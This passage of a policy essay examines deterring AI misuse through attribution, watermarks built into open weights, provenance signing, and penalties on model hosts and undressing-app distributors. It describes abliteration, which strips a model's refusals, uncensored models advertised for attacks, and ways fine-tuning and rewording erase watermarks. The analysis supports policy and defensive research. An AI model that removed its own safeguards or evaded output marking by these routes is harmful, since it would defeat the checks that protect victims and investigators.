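The method works only on people whose writing the model has already processed. Claude Opus 5.5 was given 91 stories by unfamiliar writers and identified none of the writers. The method also needs text the offender wrote, but a model-generated scam message has the model's style, and an image contains no prose.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that better attribution doesn't always strengthen deterrence, although Becker's formula suggests it should, since it raises the chance of punishment. The paper was written with cyberattacks between states in mind, but it notes that similar problems arise elsewhere in law.

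In their model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees imperfect evidence and decides whom to punish. The defender can make three kinds of error: seeing an attack that never happened (a false alarm), missing a real one, or blaming the wrong attacker. Punishing the guilty party brings the defender some benefit and punishing an innocent one brings a cost, so she acts only when she is sure enough. A potential attacker, for his part, compares his gain with the punishment that attacking would *add*. In the notation used earlier, he attacks when

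G > (p₁ − p₀) × S

where p₁ is his chance of punishment if he attacks and p₀ is his chance of punishment if he doesn't. If p₁ is 10% and p₀ is 4%, only the 6-point difference deters him. Wrongful punishment is thus a problem for deterrence as well as for justice.

If one attacker strikes more often, he becomes the natural suspect, and the others are less likely to be blamed. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always blamed Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

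Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Iran faces two possible attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure who was responsible. Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. One kind of evidence makes Iran 76% sure that Israel attacked, which is just enough for it to retaliate, and another kind arises only from Saudi attacks. In equilibrium, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

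Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Evidence that used to point only to Saudi Arabia could now point to either country, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia no longer fears a response and attacks at every opportunity. Some Saudi attacks have always looked Israeli, so the extra attacks also weaken the evidence against Israel, and Iran stops acting on that evidence too. Both countries end up attacking whenever they can.

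Seeking too much certainty can backfire even with a single suspect. Suppose the United States retaliates after attacks from North Korean servers, then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. An attack from the same servers without that code now looks more like a false alarm, and the United States hesitates to retaliate. In the numerical version of this example, North Korea's rate of attack rises from 25% to 33%. Juries could similarly come to expect a marked copy of the weights and acquit defendants whose copy had no mark.

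Other improvements always help in this model, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks when the new detections point to the right attacker. If the evidence is too weak to punish the real attacker anyway, missing an attack is better than detecting it and blaming the wrong party.

How far this carries over to AI misuse depends on the number of suspects. When there are only a few, such as the boys in one class or the gangs able to carry out a particular attack, one suspect's activity makes the others less suspect, but among thousands of strangers with the same image generator the effect is too small to notice. Extra information can backfire because the defender decides each time what to do with her evidence. If she could commit to a rule in advance, she could ignore the information whenever it did harm. Criminal courts come closer to such a commitment than states do, because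 their standard of proof is fixed.

Open-weight models could weaken the evidence used to identify offenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that attackers who use similar AI tools may be harder to tell apart, and that AI might imitate another attacker's style. It adds that AI may also help investigators process large amounts of complicated evidence. But if ten gangs all run GLM-5.3, the style of their code will mostly indicate which model they used, not which gang was responsible.

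### Accusing the wrong person

Attribution errors have nearly caused serious harm. In 1998, hackers broke into US military computers while Washington was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. Baliga and colleagues recount that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it learned that the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

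Even a test with a low error rate can produce mostly false matches when the pool of suspects is large. Suppose a test links a piece of writing to its author and wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000. If police run it on 50,000 forum members, one of whom is guilty, they should expect about 50 false matches and at most one true one. The test can help police choose whom to look at next, as long as they don't treat a match as proof. According to Desai and colleagues, when Claude Fable 5.2 named an author with at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, so police who based search warrants on that alone would search the wrong house about one time in eight.

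Developers can also be wrongly accused. In *On Attribution of Deepfakes*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) imagine an offender who fine-tunes someone else's video generator to produce child abuse material. They think the law should pursue the offender, not the original developer. But an image classifier that assigns the output of fine-tuned variants to a known related model would tend to attribute the images to the original developer's model. Zhang and colleagues also found that some generators of that period could produce any image, given the right input, so showing that a model can make an image doesn't prove that it did.

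Since finding the download account is the weakest step, a government might want to require identity checks before anyone downloads a model. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares tying an AI agent's actions to a human with the "know your customer" rules that make banks verify who their clients are. Similar rules for downloads would at best make the last two steps certain. The overall chance of tracing harmful output to a person would then be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, which is about the level at which deterrence began in the study of young offenders.

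Download records would be far less useful for tracing offenders than bank records, because a model host sees only the download, while a bank sees every payment a customer makes. As with a registration form, if one person shares the file, the host has no record of who receives it. Offenders could also use stolen identities or download the model from a website in another country.

Recording who downloads a model would mostly reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. Even if one in 10,000 of gpt-oss-120b's three million monthly downloads led to a crime, the host would collect 300 useful records each month and more than 2.9 million others. The others would include records of clinics, law firms, and perhaps dissidents who have reason to fear their own government. A thief or a hostile state could steal the list, and the police could demand it for purposes unrelated to AI.

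Identifying people by their writing requires no list, and it threatens anonymity more widely. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, which nobody had ever published. Models rarely refused such requests. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from the weights of existing models, and having an AI rewrite a text only partly hides who wrote it. The same technique can expose whistleblowers and abuse victims who write anonymously, and they usually have much more to lose than the offender.

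## Can watermarks survive when the user controls the model?

Investigators usually identify a model from unintended traces in its output, but a developer can also deliberately add a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that a detector can recognise. A company that runs its own model can watermark everything the model produces. When users run the model themselves, the watermark survives only if it is built into the weights and remains after users alter them.

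### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a sampling program turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. In KGW, the best-known watermark, the sampling program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to label part of the vocabulary "green" (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, *WoE Wrote It?*, 2026). It then raises the green tokens' scores slightly before drawing the next token. Readers don't notice the change because most sentences leave room for several suitable words.

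Anyone who has the key can reconstruct the green lists and count how many green tokens a text contains. The detector then computes

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation = (H − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, γ is the green share of the vocabulary and H is the number of green tokens in the text.

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the text has 200 tokens. Someone who wrote it without the key would use about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 6.1. If the text contains 80, z = 30 / 6.1 = 4.9, which would happen by chance in about one text in two million. If it contains 56, z is about 1, which would happen in roughly one text in six. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag texts with about 65 or more green tokens.

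Short texts provide much weaker evidence. If 40% of the tokens are green, as in the 80-token example, z falls to 2.4 in a text of only 50 tokens. Many scam messages are shorter than 50 tokens. Predictable text is also difficult to mark, because the sampling program has few alternatives to choose from. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) reports that, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, counting green tokens identified over 99% of marked continuations of research papers but less than half of the marked Python code. An attacker who uses a model to write malicious software would therefore leave a weaker watermark than one who uses it to write emails.

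### Building the mark into the weights

The sampling program applies KGW's preference for green tokens, and it normally runs on the provider's server. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model's scores and chooses their own sampling program, so they can use one without a watermark. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that watermarks applied during sampling are unsuitable for open-weight models. These watermarks are also less effective at protecting hosted models, because an offender who wants unmarked text can switch to an open-weight model of similar quality.

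The alternative is to change the weights before release so that ordinary sampling produces the signal. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this.

Distillation starts with a copy of the model that has a KGW watermark. The developer trains the release version to imitate that copy until it favours green tokens without relying on the sampling program.

GaussMark adds small random numbers to some of the weights. To test a text, the developer calculates which changes to those weights would make the text more probable. If the marked model generated the text, those changes tend to correlate with the random numbers.

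OpenStamp, by Bakshi and colleagues, changes only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token scores. The preceding text determines which of 254 green lists influence the next word. Similar contexts favour similar lists, so the mark can survive some rewording. The developer tests a text by comparing its probability under the marked model and under the original.

In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a distilled model learns the watermark's green-list rule imperfectly, so the detector looks for a pattern that the model doesn't quite produce. Their method, OpenMark, trains the model and the detection rule together so that the two match. It also trains the model to keep the mark when its weights change in the ways most likely to erase it.

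WoE ("Watermarking of Experts") marks mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. The developer secretly selects three experts and trains them to favour green tokens. To check a text, the developer runs it through the marked model and counts green tokens only where those three experts are active. Te Lintelo and colleagues designed WoE to trace text from stolen weights, but it could also mark a public release.

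OpenStamp and WoE both require the developer to keep the unmarked original private, since anyone who had both versions could compare them and find the mark. So neither can protect a model whose original weights are already public. This secrecy also means that police can't run the test themselves and would have to ask the developer, which may be in another country and may not want to confirm that its model wrote a scam.

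These methods all mark the output. Other methods, such as the one in *SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026), help a company prove that someone copied its model, but they require access to the suspect model and leave no signal in its text.

### What remains after fine-tuning

People often alter open-weight models for legitimate reasons. Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 edited models on Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads in total. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer, left nearly all the watermarks they tested intact, but fine-tuning did much more damage.

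The table below gives the share of marked texts that detectors recognised before and after ordinary fine-tuning, with detectors set to a false positive rate of 1% or less. The OpenStamp figures come from an independent test in Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard's *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (2026). The teams behind WoE and OpenMark ran the other tests.

| Method | Model | False positive rate | Fine-tuning | Before | After |
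|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled KGW | OLMoE | 1% | 1,000 steps, web text | 90.1% | 17.2% |
| GaussMark | OLMoE | 1% | 1,000 steps, web text | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| WoE | OLMoE | 1% | 1,000 steps, web text | 95.3% | 60.4% |
| WoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1% | 1,000 steps, web text | 91.6% | 65.5% |
| Distilled KGW | Llama-3-8B | 1% | 1,500 steps, mathematics | 83% | 8% |
| OpenMark | Llama-3-8B | 1% | 1,500 steps, mathematics | 92% | 17% |
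| OpenStamp | Llama-2-7B | At most 1% | 500 steps, web text | 94.8% | 28.8% |
| OpenStamp | Mistral-7B | At most 1% | 500 steps, web text | 85.4% | 11.6% |

The fairest comparisons are between methods tested on the same model with the same fine-tuning. On OLMoE, WoE clearly outlasted the other two, although its inventors ran the test and had to adapt GaussMark, which was designed for models without experts. On Llama-3-8B, OpenMark outlasted distillation. We can't tell from the table whether WoE is better than OpenMark, because they were tested with different models, training text and amounts of training.

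OpenStamp's low figures partly reflect a harder test. Shekhar and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens, whereas Bakshi and colleagues used 200. Shekhar and colleagues also set a threshold that guaranteed a false positive rate of at most 1%. The actual rate was probably lower, since the detector flagged none of the 500 unmarked texts for either model. A more lenient threshold would have caught more of the marked texts.

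Bakshi and colleagues obtained much better results when they fine-tuned watermarked models to follow instructions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector still recognised all of Llama-2-7B's news text, but only 69.9% of its answers to instructions. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 99.8% and 45.4%. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that a watermark fades fastest on the kind of text used for fine-tuning. If that holds generally, a model fine-tuned to write scam messages would lose its watermark on scam messages first.

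Other published figures look better because the tests allowed more false alarms. Gloaguen and colleagues set the false positive rate at 5%. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, they could still detect 22% of texts from a distilled version of Llama-2-7B and 29% from a GaussMark version, down from 99% for both. In the OpenMark test that left 17% detectable at a false positive rate of 1%, raising the rate to 5% increased the figure to 37%.

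All these fine-tuning results come from models with fewer than 16 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 700 billion. Larger models might retain a watermark better or worse. Gloaguen and colleagues found that training a small model on far more marked text made its watermark last longer, but they doubted this would be affordable for the largest models.

Offenders can also have another model reword the text. When te Lintelo and colleagues tested this, WoE's detection rate fell to 34.9% for OLMoE and 57.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. OpenStamp's designers built it with rewording in mind, and in their own test its detection rate was 90.7% on Llama-2-7B and 79.1% on Mistral-7B.

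A watermark that survives identifies a model reliably. Xue and colleagues put a different watermark in each of three models and ran each detector on the output of all three. Each detector flagged 91% to 92% of the texts from its own model and at most 1.3% of the texts from either of the other two. Current methods are less reliable at identifying open-weight models that have no watermark.

Developers can build watermarks into image generators too. Xue and colleagues detected 90% of images from a watermarked generator that had not been fine-tuned, at a false positive rate of 1%. But the people who make abusive images mostly use fine-tuned variants, so a watermark would have to survive fine-tuning to be of much use against them. Many of those variants also descend from generators released without a watermark in their weights.

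### Is a permanent watermark possible?

Even a watermark that survived every change to the weights might not survive changes to the output. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak watermarks, which resist a specified set of edits, from strong ones, which an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without making the content noticeably worse. The paper proves that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible.

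The attacker must be able to judge whether a changed version answers the original request as well as the marked version did. The attacker also needs a way to make small random changes that often preserve quality. If repeated enough times, these changes must be able to reach the whole range of good answers.

The proof uses the fact that a detector with few false positives can flag only a small fraction of all possible good answers. Someone who keeps making random changes to a watermarked answer, and rejects any that lower its quality, will eventually reach one the detector doesn't flag. This works even if the attacker doesn't know the key or which watermark the developer used. The meaning can change, because the attacker needs only an equally good answer. For example, a student who wants an essay without a watermark would be happy with a different essay that earned the same grade.

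Zhang and colleagues tried this on three text watermarks and reduced the average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 judged the results and only slightly preferred the original texts. The researchers also removed two image watermarks with minor loss of quality.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the assumptions hold in practice. They made as many as 1,000 small edits to each text, then asked language models which of two originals it came from. The models eventually got all 4,555 cases right, so the edited texts could still be traced to their originals. The best automated judge of quality was right only about 77% of the time. Attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, but in only about 10% after human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse.

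This is good evidence that removing a watermark was harder in early 2025 than the proof suggests, but it does not refute the proof, which holds whenever its assumptions do. A text can also lose its watermark while resembling its original, so passing the test of origins doesn't mean that the watermark survived. Zhang and colleagues expected both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved, and models have improved a lot since 2025.

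The dispute matters less for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because both papers assume that the attacker has only models weaker than the one that produced the text. Someone with an unmarked model of equal quality can generate a new text instead of removing the watermark.

### When most flags are false

A platform looking for watermarked posts has to check many unmarked ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts carry a watermark, and the detector recognises 60% of marked posts with a false positive rate of 1%, roughly what WoE achieved on OLMoE after fine-tuning. The detector correctly flags 600 posts and wrongly flags 9,990, which is 1% of the other 999,000. Only about one flagged post in 18 has a watermark.

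| False positive rate | Marked posts flagged | Unmarked posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 49,950 | 1% |
| 1% | 600 | 9,990 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 38% |
| 0.01% | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The table makes stricter detectors look better than they are, because lowering the false positive rate also means recognising fewer marked posts. The real false positive rate may also be higher than the developer thinks. When te Lintelo and colleagues set WoE's threshold using only text from the unmarked OLMoE model, a detector meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts flagged 4.7% of human-written ones. They fixed this by also testing the threshold on human writing and on text from other models.

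Combining evidence from several posts helps much more. Suppose a platform examines ten messages from each account and acts only if the detector flags at least three. If the flags are independent, the platform catches about 99% of accounts that send only watermarked messages and wrongly flags about one innocent account in 9,000. In practice the flags won't be fully independent, since a person whose style triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again. Still, this method works better against fraud, where one account may write to hundreds of people, than against someone who posts a single fake nude.

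Correctly detecting a watermark doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong. Most people use a watermarked model for ordinary tasks, such as translating a letter or writing an advertisement, and their text carries the same watermark as a scammer's.

### What the law requires

Watermarking puts a developer at a disadvantage and mostly benefits other people. WoE made the models' text about 14% less predictable to another model, a rough sign of lower quality, and slightly reduced their scores on standard tests. A developer that marks its weights also has to compete with developers that don't. Governments have therefore begun to require marking.

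The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026, with an extension to 2 December for systems already on the market. Open-source systems are exempt from many of the Act's other requirements but not from this one.

The Act is less clear about people who publish only weights. The marking duty falls on providers of AI *systems*, which people can use directly, and a file of weights is usually only a component of one. A company that builds an image app around a downloaded model must mark the app's output, whether or not the model's developer built in a watermark. Model hosts have no marking duty of their own. The Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but not when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Offenders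 are unlikely to comply with this requirement even when it applies.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it does not apply to written scams. Since 2 August 2026, providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users have had to put a hidden disclosure in the output and offer a free tool that detects it. The disclosure names the provider and the system and gives the time of creation. The tool may not reveal personal information about the user.

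A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the disclosure working. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revoking the licence does not delete the files of a model that has already been downloaded.

From 1 January 2027, California will also forbid websites that host models for download from knowingly offering a system that lacks the required disclosures. This could matter more than the duty on providers, because a website can remove an altered copy that its maker doesn't intend to fix. But the rule applies only when the website knows the disclosures are missing, and checking whether each of hundreds of thousands of model files still produces a working mark would be a large task.

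### Signing what is real

A publisher can vouch for authentic content instead of marking fakes. The most widely used standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. A camera that supports the standard computes a hash of each photograph, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image. The camera attaches a record of when and how the picture was made, then signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Editing software can add its own signed entries. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the record is genuine and the picture unchanged.

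Signing authentic media doesn't depend on the offender's cooperation, so it works no matter which model made a fake. Someone who generates a false photograph can't sign it as a newspaper's without the newspaper's key. False positives are much less of a problem than with a watermark, because a forged signature practically never passes the check unless someone steals the key or tricks the device that holds it into signing a fake.

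Most genuine pictures have no record. Older cameras don't produce one, and websites often strip it from uploaded photographs, so a missing record is only weak evidence that a picture is fake. The record can also expose a photographer who needs to stay anonymous.

Signed records are most useful when a victim would otherwise be deceived. A bank could sign its messages, and its customers could learn to distrust unsigned ones. Signed records do much less for someone whose classmates are passing round a fake nude of her, because the picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

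### Would a watermark deter anyone?

With a perfect watermark, investigators could identify the model that produced an output, but not the person who ran it. In the illustrative chain from harmful output to offender, raising the chance of identifying the model from 60% to 100% increased the overall chance of finding the offender only from 0.9% to 1.5%. The best detection rate in the table for OLMoE after fine-tuning was also about 60%, so a watermark with that rate might not increase the overall chance at all.

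People might still overestimate what a watermark reveals. A teenager who hears that an image app marks its pictures may assume that the mark contains his name and decide not to use the app. Swedish file sharers seem to have made a similar mistake about the law in 2009, but the deterrent effect had nearly disappeared after six months. Members of the dark-web forum that Europol described would probably learn sooner that a mark doesn't identify them, because they already advise one another on avoiding detection.

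Platforms have more to gain from watermarks than the police do. A service could limit how many strangers an account may contact if its messages repeatedly carry a watermark, which would make mass fraud less profitable without identifying anyone. This is deterrence by denial, and it also affects honest businesses that use the same model for their newsletters. Watermarks don't deter mass-casualty weapons, either by denial or by punishment, since there is usually no published output to check.

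Police who handle CSAM might use watermarks to decide which images to investigate first, because a picture of a real child may mean that someone is still abusing that child. A false positive could do serious harm. At a rate of 1%, a detector run on 10,000 photographs of real children would label 100 of them as artificial. Even a correct match doesn't rule out a real victim, because an offender can use a marked model to alter a photograph of one. Police could use a watermark as one clue among several, but they couldn't safely set a case aside because of it.

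Offenders can also avoid watermarks by choosing a model that never had one. Many capable models without watermarks are already in circulation, and no law can add watermarks to the copies people have on their own computers.

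## What happens when sites and apps that distribute models are held responsible?

Most offenders download the model they misuse from a model host or pay for an app that runs one. These businesses have web addresses, customers and usually bank accounts, so a government that can't find the offenders may threaten the businesses with penalties instead. The businesses can act as gatekeepers, which are third parties that can prevent an offence by withholding something the offender needs.

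### Kraakman's four conditions

The American legal scholar Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who did not commit an offence but could have prevented it, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. He thought this likely to work under four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that the state can realistically impose deters the people who commit it.
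2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can prevent it reliably, whatever the offenders want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. The law can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

People who make sexual images at home meet the first condition, since their chance of punishment is probably below 0.5% a year. Users of undressing apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, are a less clear case. A girl targeted by a classmate can often guess who did it, and the school can punish him.

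Model hosts largely meet the second condition. The woman in a fake nude isn't the host's customer, and the harm to her doesn't hurt the host's business unless it becomes a scandal. The operator of an undressing app makes money from each abusive image, so he wants more of them. He is therefore more an offender than a gatekeeper. The gatekeepers in his case are the app stores, search engines and advertising platforms that bring him customers.

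The third condition is the hardest to meet. A host can delete a file but not the copies people have already downloaded, and another host may offer the same file. Undressing apps have more control over their users because many of those users couldn't run a model themselves, but they can switch to another app.

The difficulty of detection depends on the kind of file. An undressing app is easy to find because it is advertised for that purpose, as is an image model named after an actress. It is much harder to tell whether someone will use an uncensored language model for crime or for security research.

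Where the conditions hold, the main advantage of holding distributors responsible is the certainty of identifying the offender. Investigators can immediately find a company that operates openly, and it can't deny hosting a file that anyone can see on its website. Unlike Shavell's judgment-proof offender, it also has assets to lose, so a moderate fine may be enough to deter it. None of this applies to an operator who hides behind shell companies.

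### A few busy uploaders

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied two large model hosts, Hugging Face and Civitai. Civitai specialises in image models, and by the end of 2024 it offered 34,439 model variants that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Nearly all were meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. Some of these people were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 such variants examined more closely across both sites, 96% depicted women.

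Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the "Celebrity" variants, and one of them had uploaded 975. Half of the accounts had shared just one variant each, so the other half had uploaded about 96% of the total. Closing those roughly 1,400 accounts would have removed nearly the whole collection. A website can close that many accounts in an afternoon, whereas police could hardly investigate everyone behind 14.9 million downloads.

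The uploaders could open new accounts, and users could make their own variants. About 80% of the variants were LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an image generator something new without changing its original weights. Making one takes as few as 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Someone who wants fake nudes of a colleague wouldn't find a LoRA of her on Civitai and would have to make it himself. He would use the site for the base model, which most people download for innocent reasons.

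The effect of a host's rules also depends on what they forbid. Civitai banned suggestive images of real people on its pages but not the models that could make them, so an uploader could stay within the rules by illustrating the model with non-suggestive pictures. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy", and 0.2% had the tag "nude", so a search for models labelled as sexual would have missed most of them. A rule against depicting any real person without consent is easier to enforce because the host can find the files by the person's name. Hugging Face had such a rule, and Hawkins and colleagues found fewer than 200 deepfake variants there, compared with almost 1,900 on Civitai. The rule may explain only part of the difference, because they included only two families of models and left out rarely downloaded files, and because Civitai attracts more of the people who make image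 models.

Civitai did enforce its rules on children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to make CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site meant to produce realistic pictures of minors. They relied on the models' names and descriptions and generated no images, so they would have missed a mislabelled model.

### Uncensored variants on Hugging Face

There is a similar market for uncensored variants of language models. A popular way to make them is abliteration, which removes the part of a model that makes it refuse requests. Abliteration builds on a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internal workings could determine whether it refused.

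Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to a report carried by the American public radio station WYSU (2026). By July it had more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" (after a tool for removing refusals), according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published by the news site Transformer. The July figure covers more tags, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the number of abliterated models grew between May and July.

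| What was counted | Where | When | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image models tagged "Celebrity" | Civitai | December 2024 | 34,439 |
| Abliterated models | Hugging Face | 2024 | About 600 |
| Abliterated models | Hugging Face | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |
| Models tagged abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" | Hugging Face | July 2026 | Over 6,500 |

Models that answer every question make up about 0.2% of the three million models on Hugging Face. Their tags make them easy to find, but Hugging Face's content policy doesn't clearly forbid them. The policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. These models will write malicious code if someone asks, but their makers can say they didn't design them for that.

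In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 variant whose name did not mention such operations, and said this variant refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Stokel-Walker found other models still online that their uploaders openly advertised for attacks, including one that its makers said had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed the first model and left the others. If a host removes models only because of their names, uploaders will learn to choose names that don't mention attacks.

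In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. A large owner with other businesses to protect may have more reason to avoid a scandal, but Nvidia also sells the chips that people use to run these models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised to keep the site open to models "from every model builder". That commits Nvidia to openness in general, but not necessarily to hosting every altered copy of a model.

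People who make uncensored variants say that removing refusals doesn't make a model criminal. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the Heretic tool, told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine". The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that Weidmann also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. His claim is hard to check because nobody seems to have measured who downloads these models. They do have defensive uses, though, as Hugging Face found when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

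Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that defenders need models with their refusals removed, but he objects to distributing them to everyone, even though he says determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Arditi says he feels torn. He would reportedly like a middle way between models that only their developers control and models with almost every restriction removed, so that people could customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

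Woodward's distinction seems the right one for deterrence. Anthropic put the cost of altering GLM-5.3 at $1,200 for a practised team. A ransomware gang can pay that, but a teenager probably can't, and wouldn't know how to do the work. Taking down models that have already been altered would therefore discourage beginners most. However, criminal businesses may run such models for their customers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes an earlier study of 212 cases of malicious AI services, some of which ran uncensored models. Such a service needs to download a model only once, so later takedowns wouldn't stop it from using that model.

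### Where Civitai's models went

In 2025, Civitai banned models of real people after payment firms pressed it over its content. Like spammers who depended on banks, the site depended on a service that it couldn't easily replace. The payment firms secured the ban without suing anyone or identifying any users.

Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. This displacement was only partial. Civitai had 34,439 "Celebrity" variants at the end of 2024, and uploaders were adding almost 2,400 a month, so at most about 15% of them reappeared in that collection. Others may have gone to private groups or smaller sites, where nobody has counted them.

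The 5,000 models that ended up on Hugging Face may also have been the ones people wanted most. If so, the ban reduced the number of available models by much more than it reduced abuse. The ban probably did more to keep newcomers from stumbling upon the models, which were no longer listed on a popular site alongside ordinary art tools. Hugging Face's rules already forbade content showing people without their consent, so the models' arrival there shows that a rule achieves little when the host waits for complaints before enforcing it.

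Hugging Face also lets users publish Spaces, small web apps that run a model so that visitors needn't download it. In July 2026, *Unmoderated by Design* reported an audit of popular Spaces by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms. AI Forensics also created Spaces of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of the total) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. It also found that 6.7% targeted a minor. People who use a free image tool with no account may not be typical of the site's visitors, but a host that looked at these requests would almost certainly notice the pattern.

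Only 3% of the Hugging Face Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of moderation. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that seven of the nine leading image tools undressed a woman in response to a plain request. Transformer had reported in June that Hugging Face hosted undressing tools aimed at senior American politicians. The company has the least excuse for not moderating Spaces, because the models run online and the host could put a filter in front of them. If Hugging Face closed these Spaces, some visitors would download the models and continue in private, but many would lack the equipment or patience to do so.

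### Undressing apps in court and in the app stores

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing websites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By mid-2025, ten had gone offline or stopped serving California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000.

But demand for such sites doesn't seem to have fallen. The ten most popular ones drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), while the 16 sites in the lawsuit had averaged about 33 million a month. This suggests that visitors to the sites that closed moved to others. The comparison can't show that the market grew, because the two groups contain different sites and the counts may use different methods.

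App stores appear to have removed the most blatant products. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse, found no app in Apple's or Google's store made specifically for undressing people. But when its researchers searched on Google, they immediately found pages comparing undressing websites. Websites don't need the approval that app stores require before anyone can install an app.

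Other figures suggest that the stores are still an important route. Euronews' *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (2026) puts downloads of deepfake pornography apps at more than 705 million worldwide. Both findings could be true if many of the downloads were of general photo or face-swapping apps that can also undress people. In that case, most of the 705 million downloads may have been unrelated to abuse, and a store would have to test what each app does with a photograph, because it couldn't identify the offending apps from their descriptions.

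Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, blocks searches for terms such as "nudify" and has sued a company that advertised undressing tools on its services. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* cites later research by the publication Indicator that found the problem was still widespread. An advertiser whose account Meta closes can open another under a new name with little effort.

### The European ban

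Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make CSAM or realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The European Parliament had approved the ban in June by 423 votes to 57. The ban covers placing such a system on the EU market, putting it into service and using it (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers of general image tools must also build in safeguards against producing this material, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

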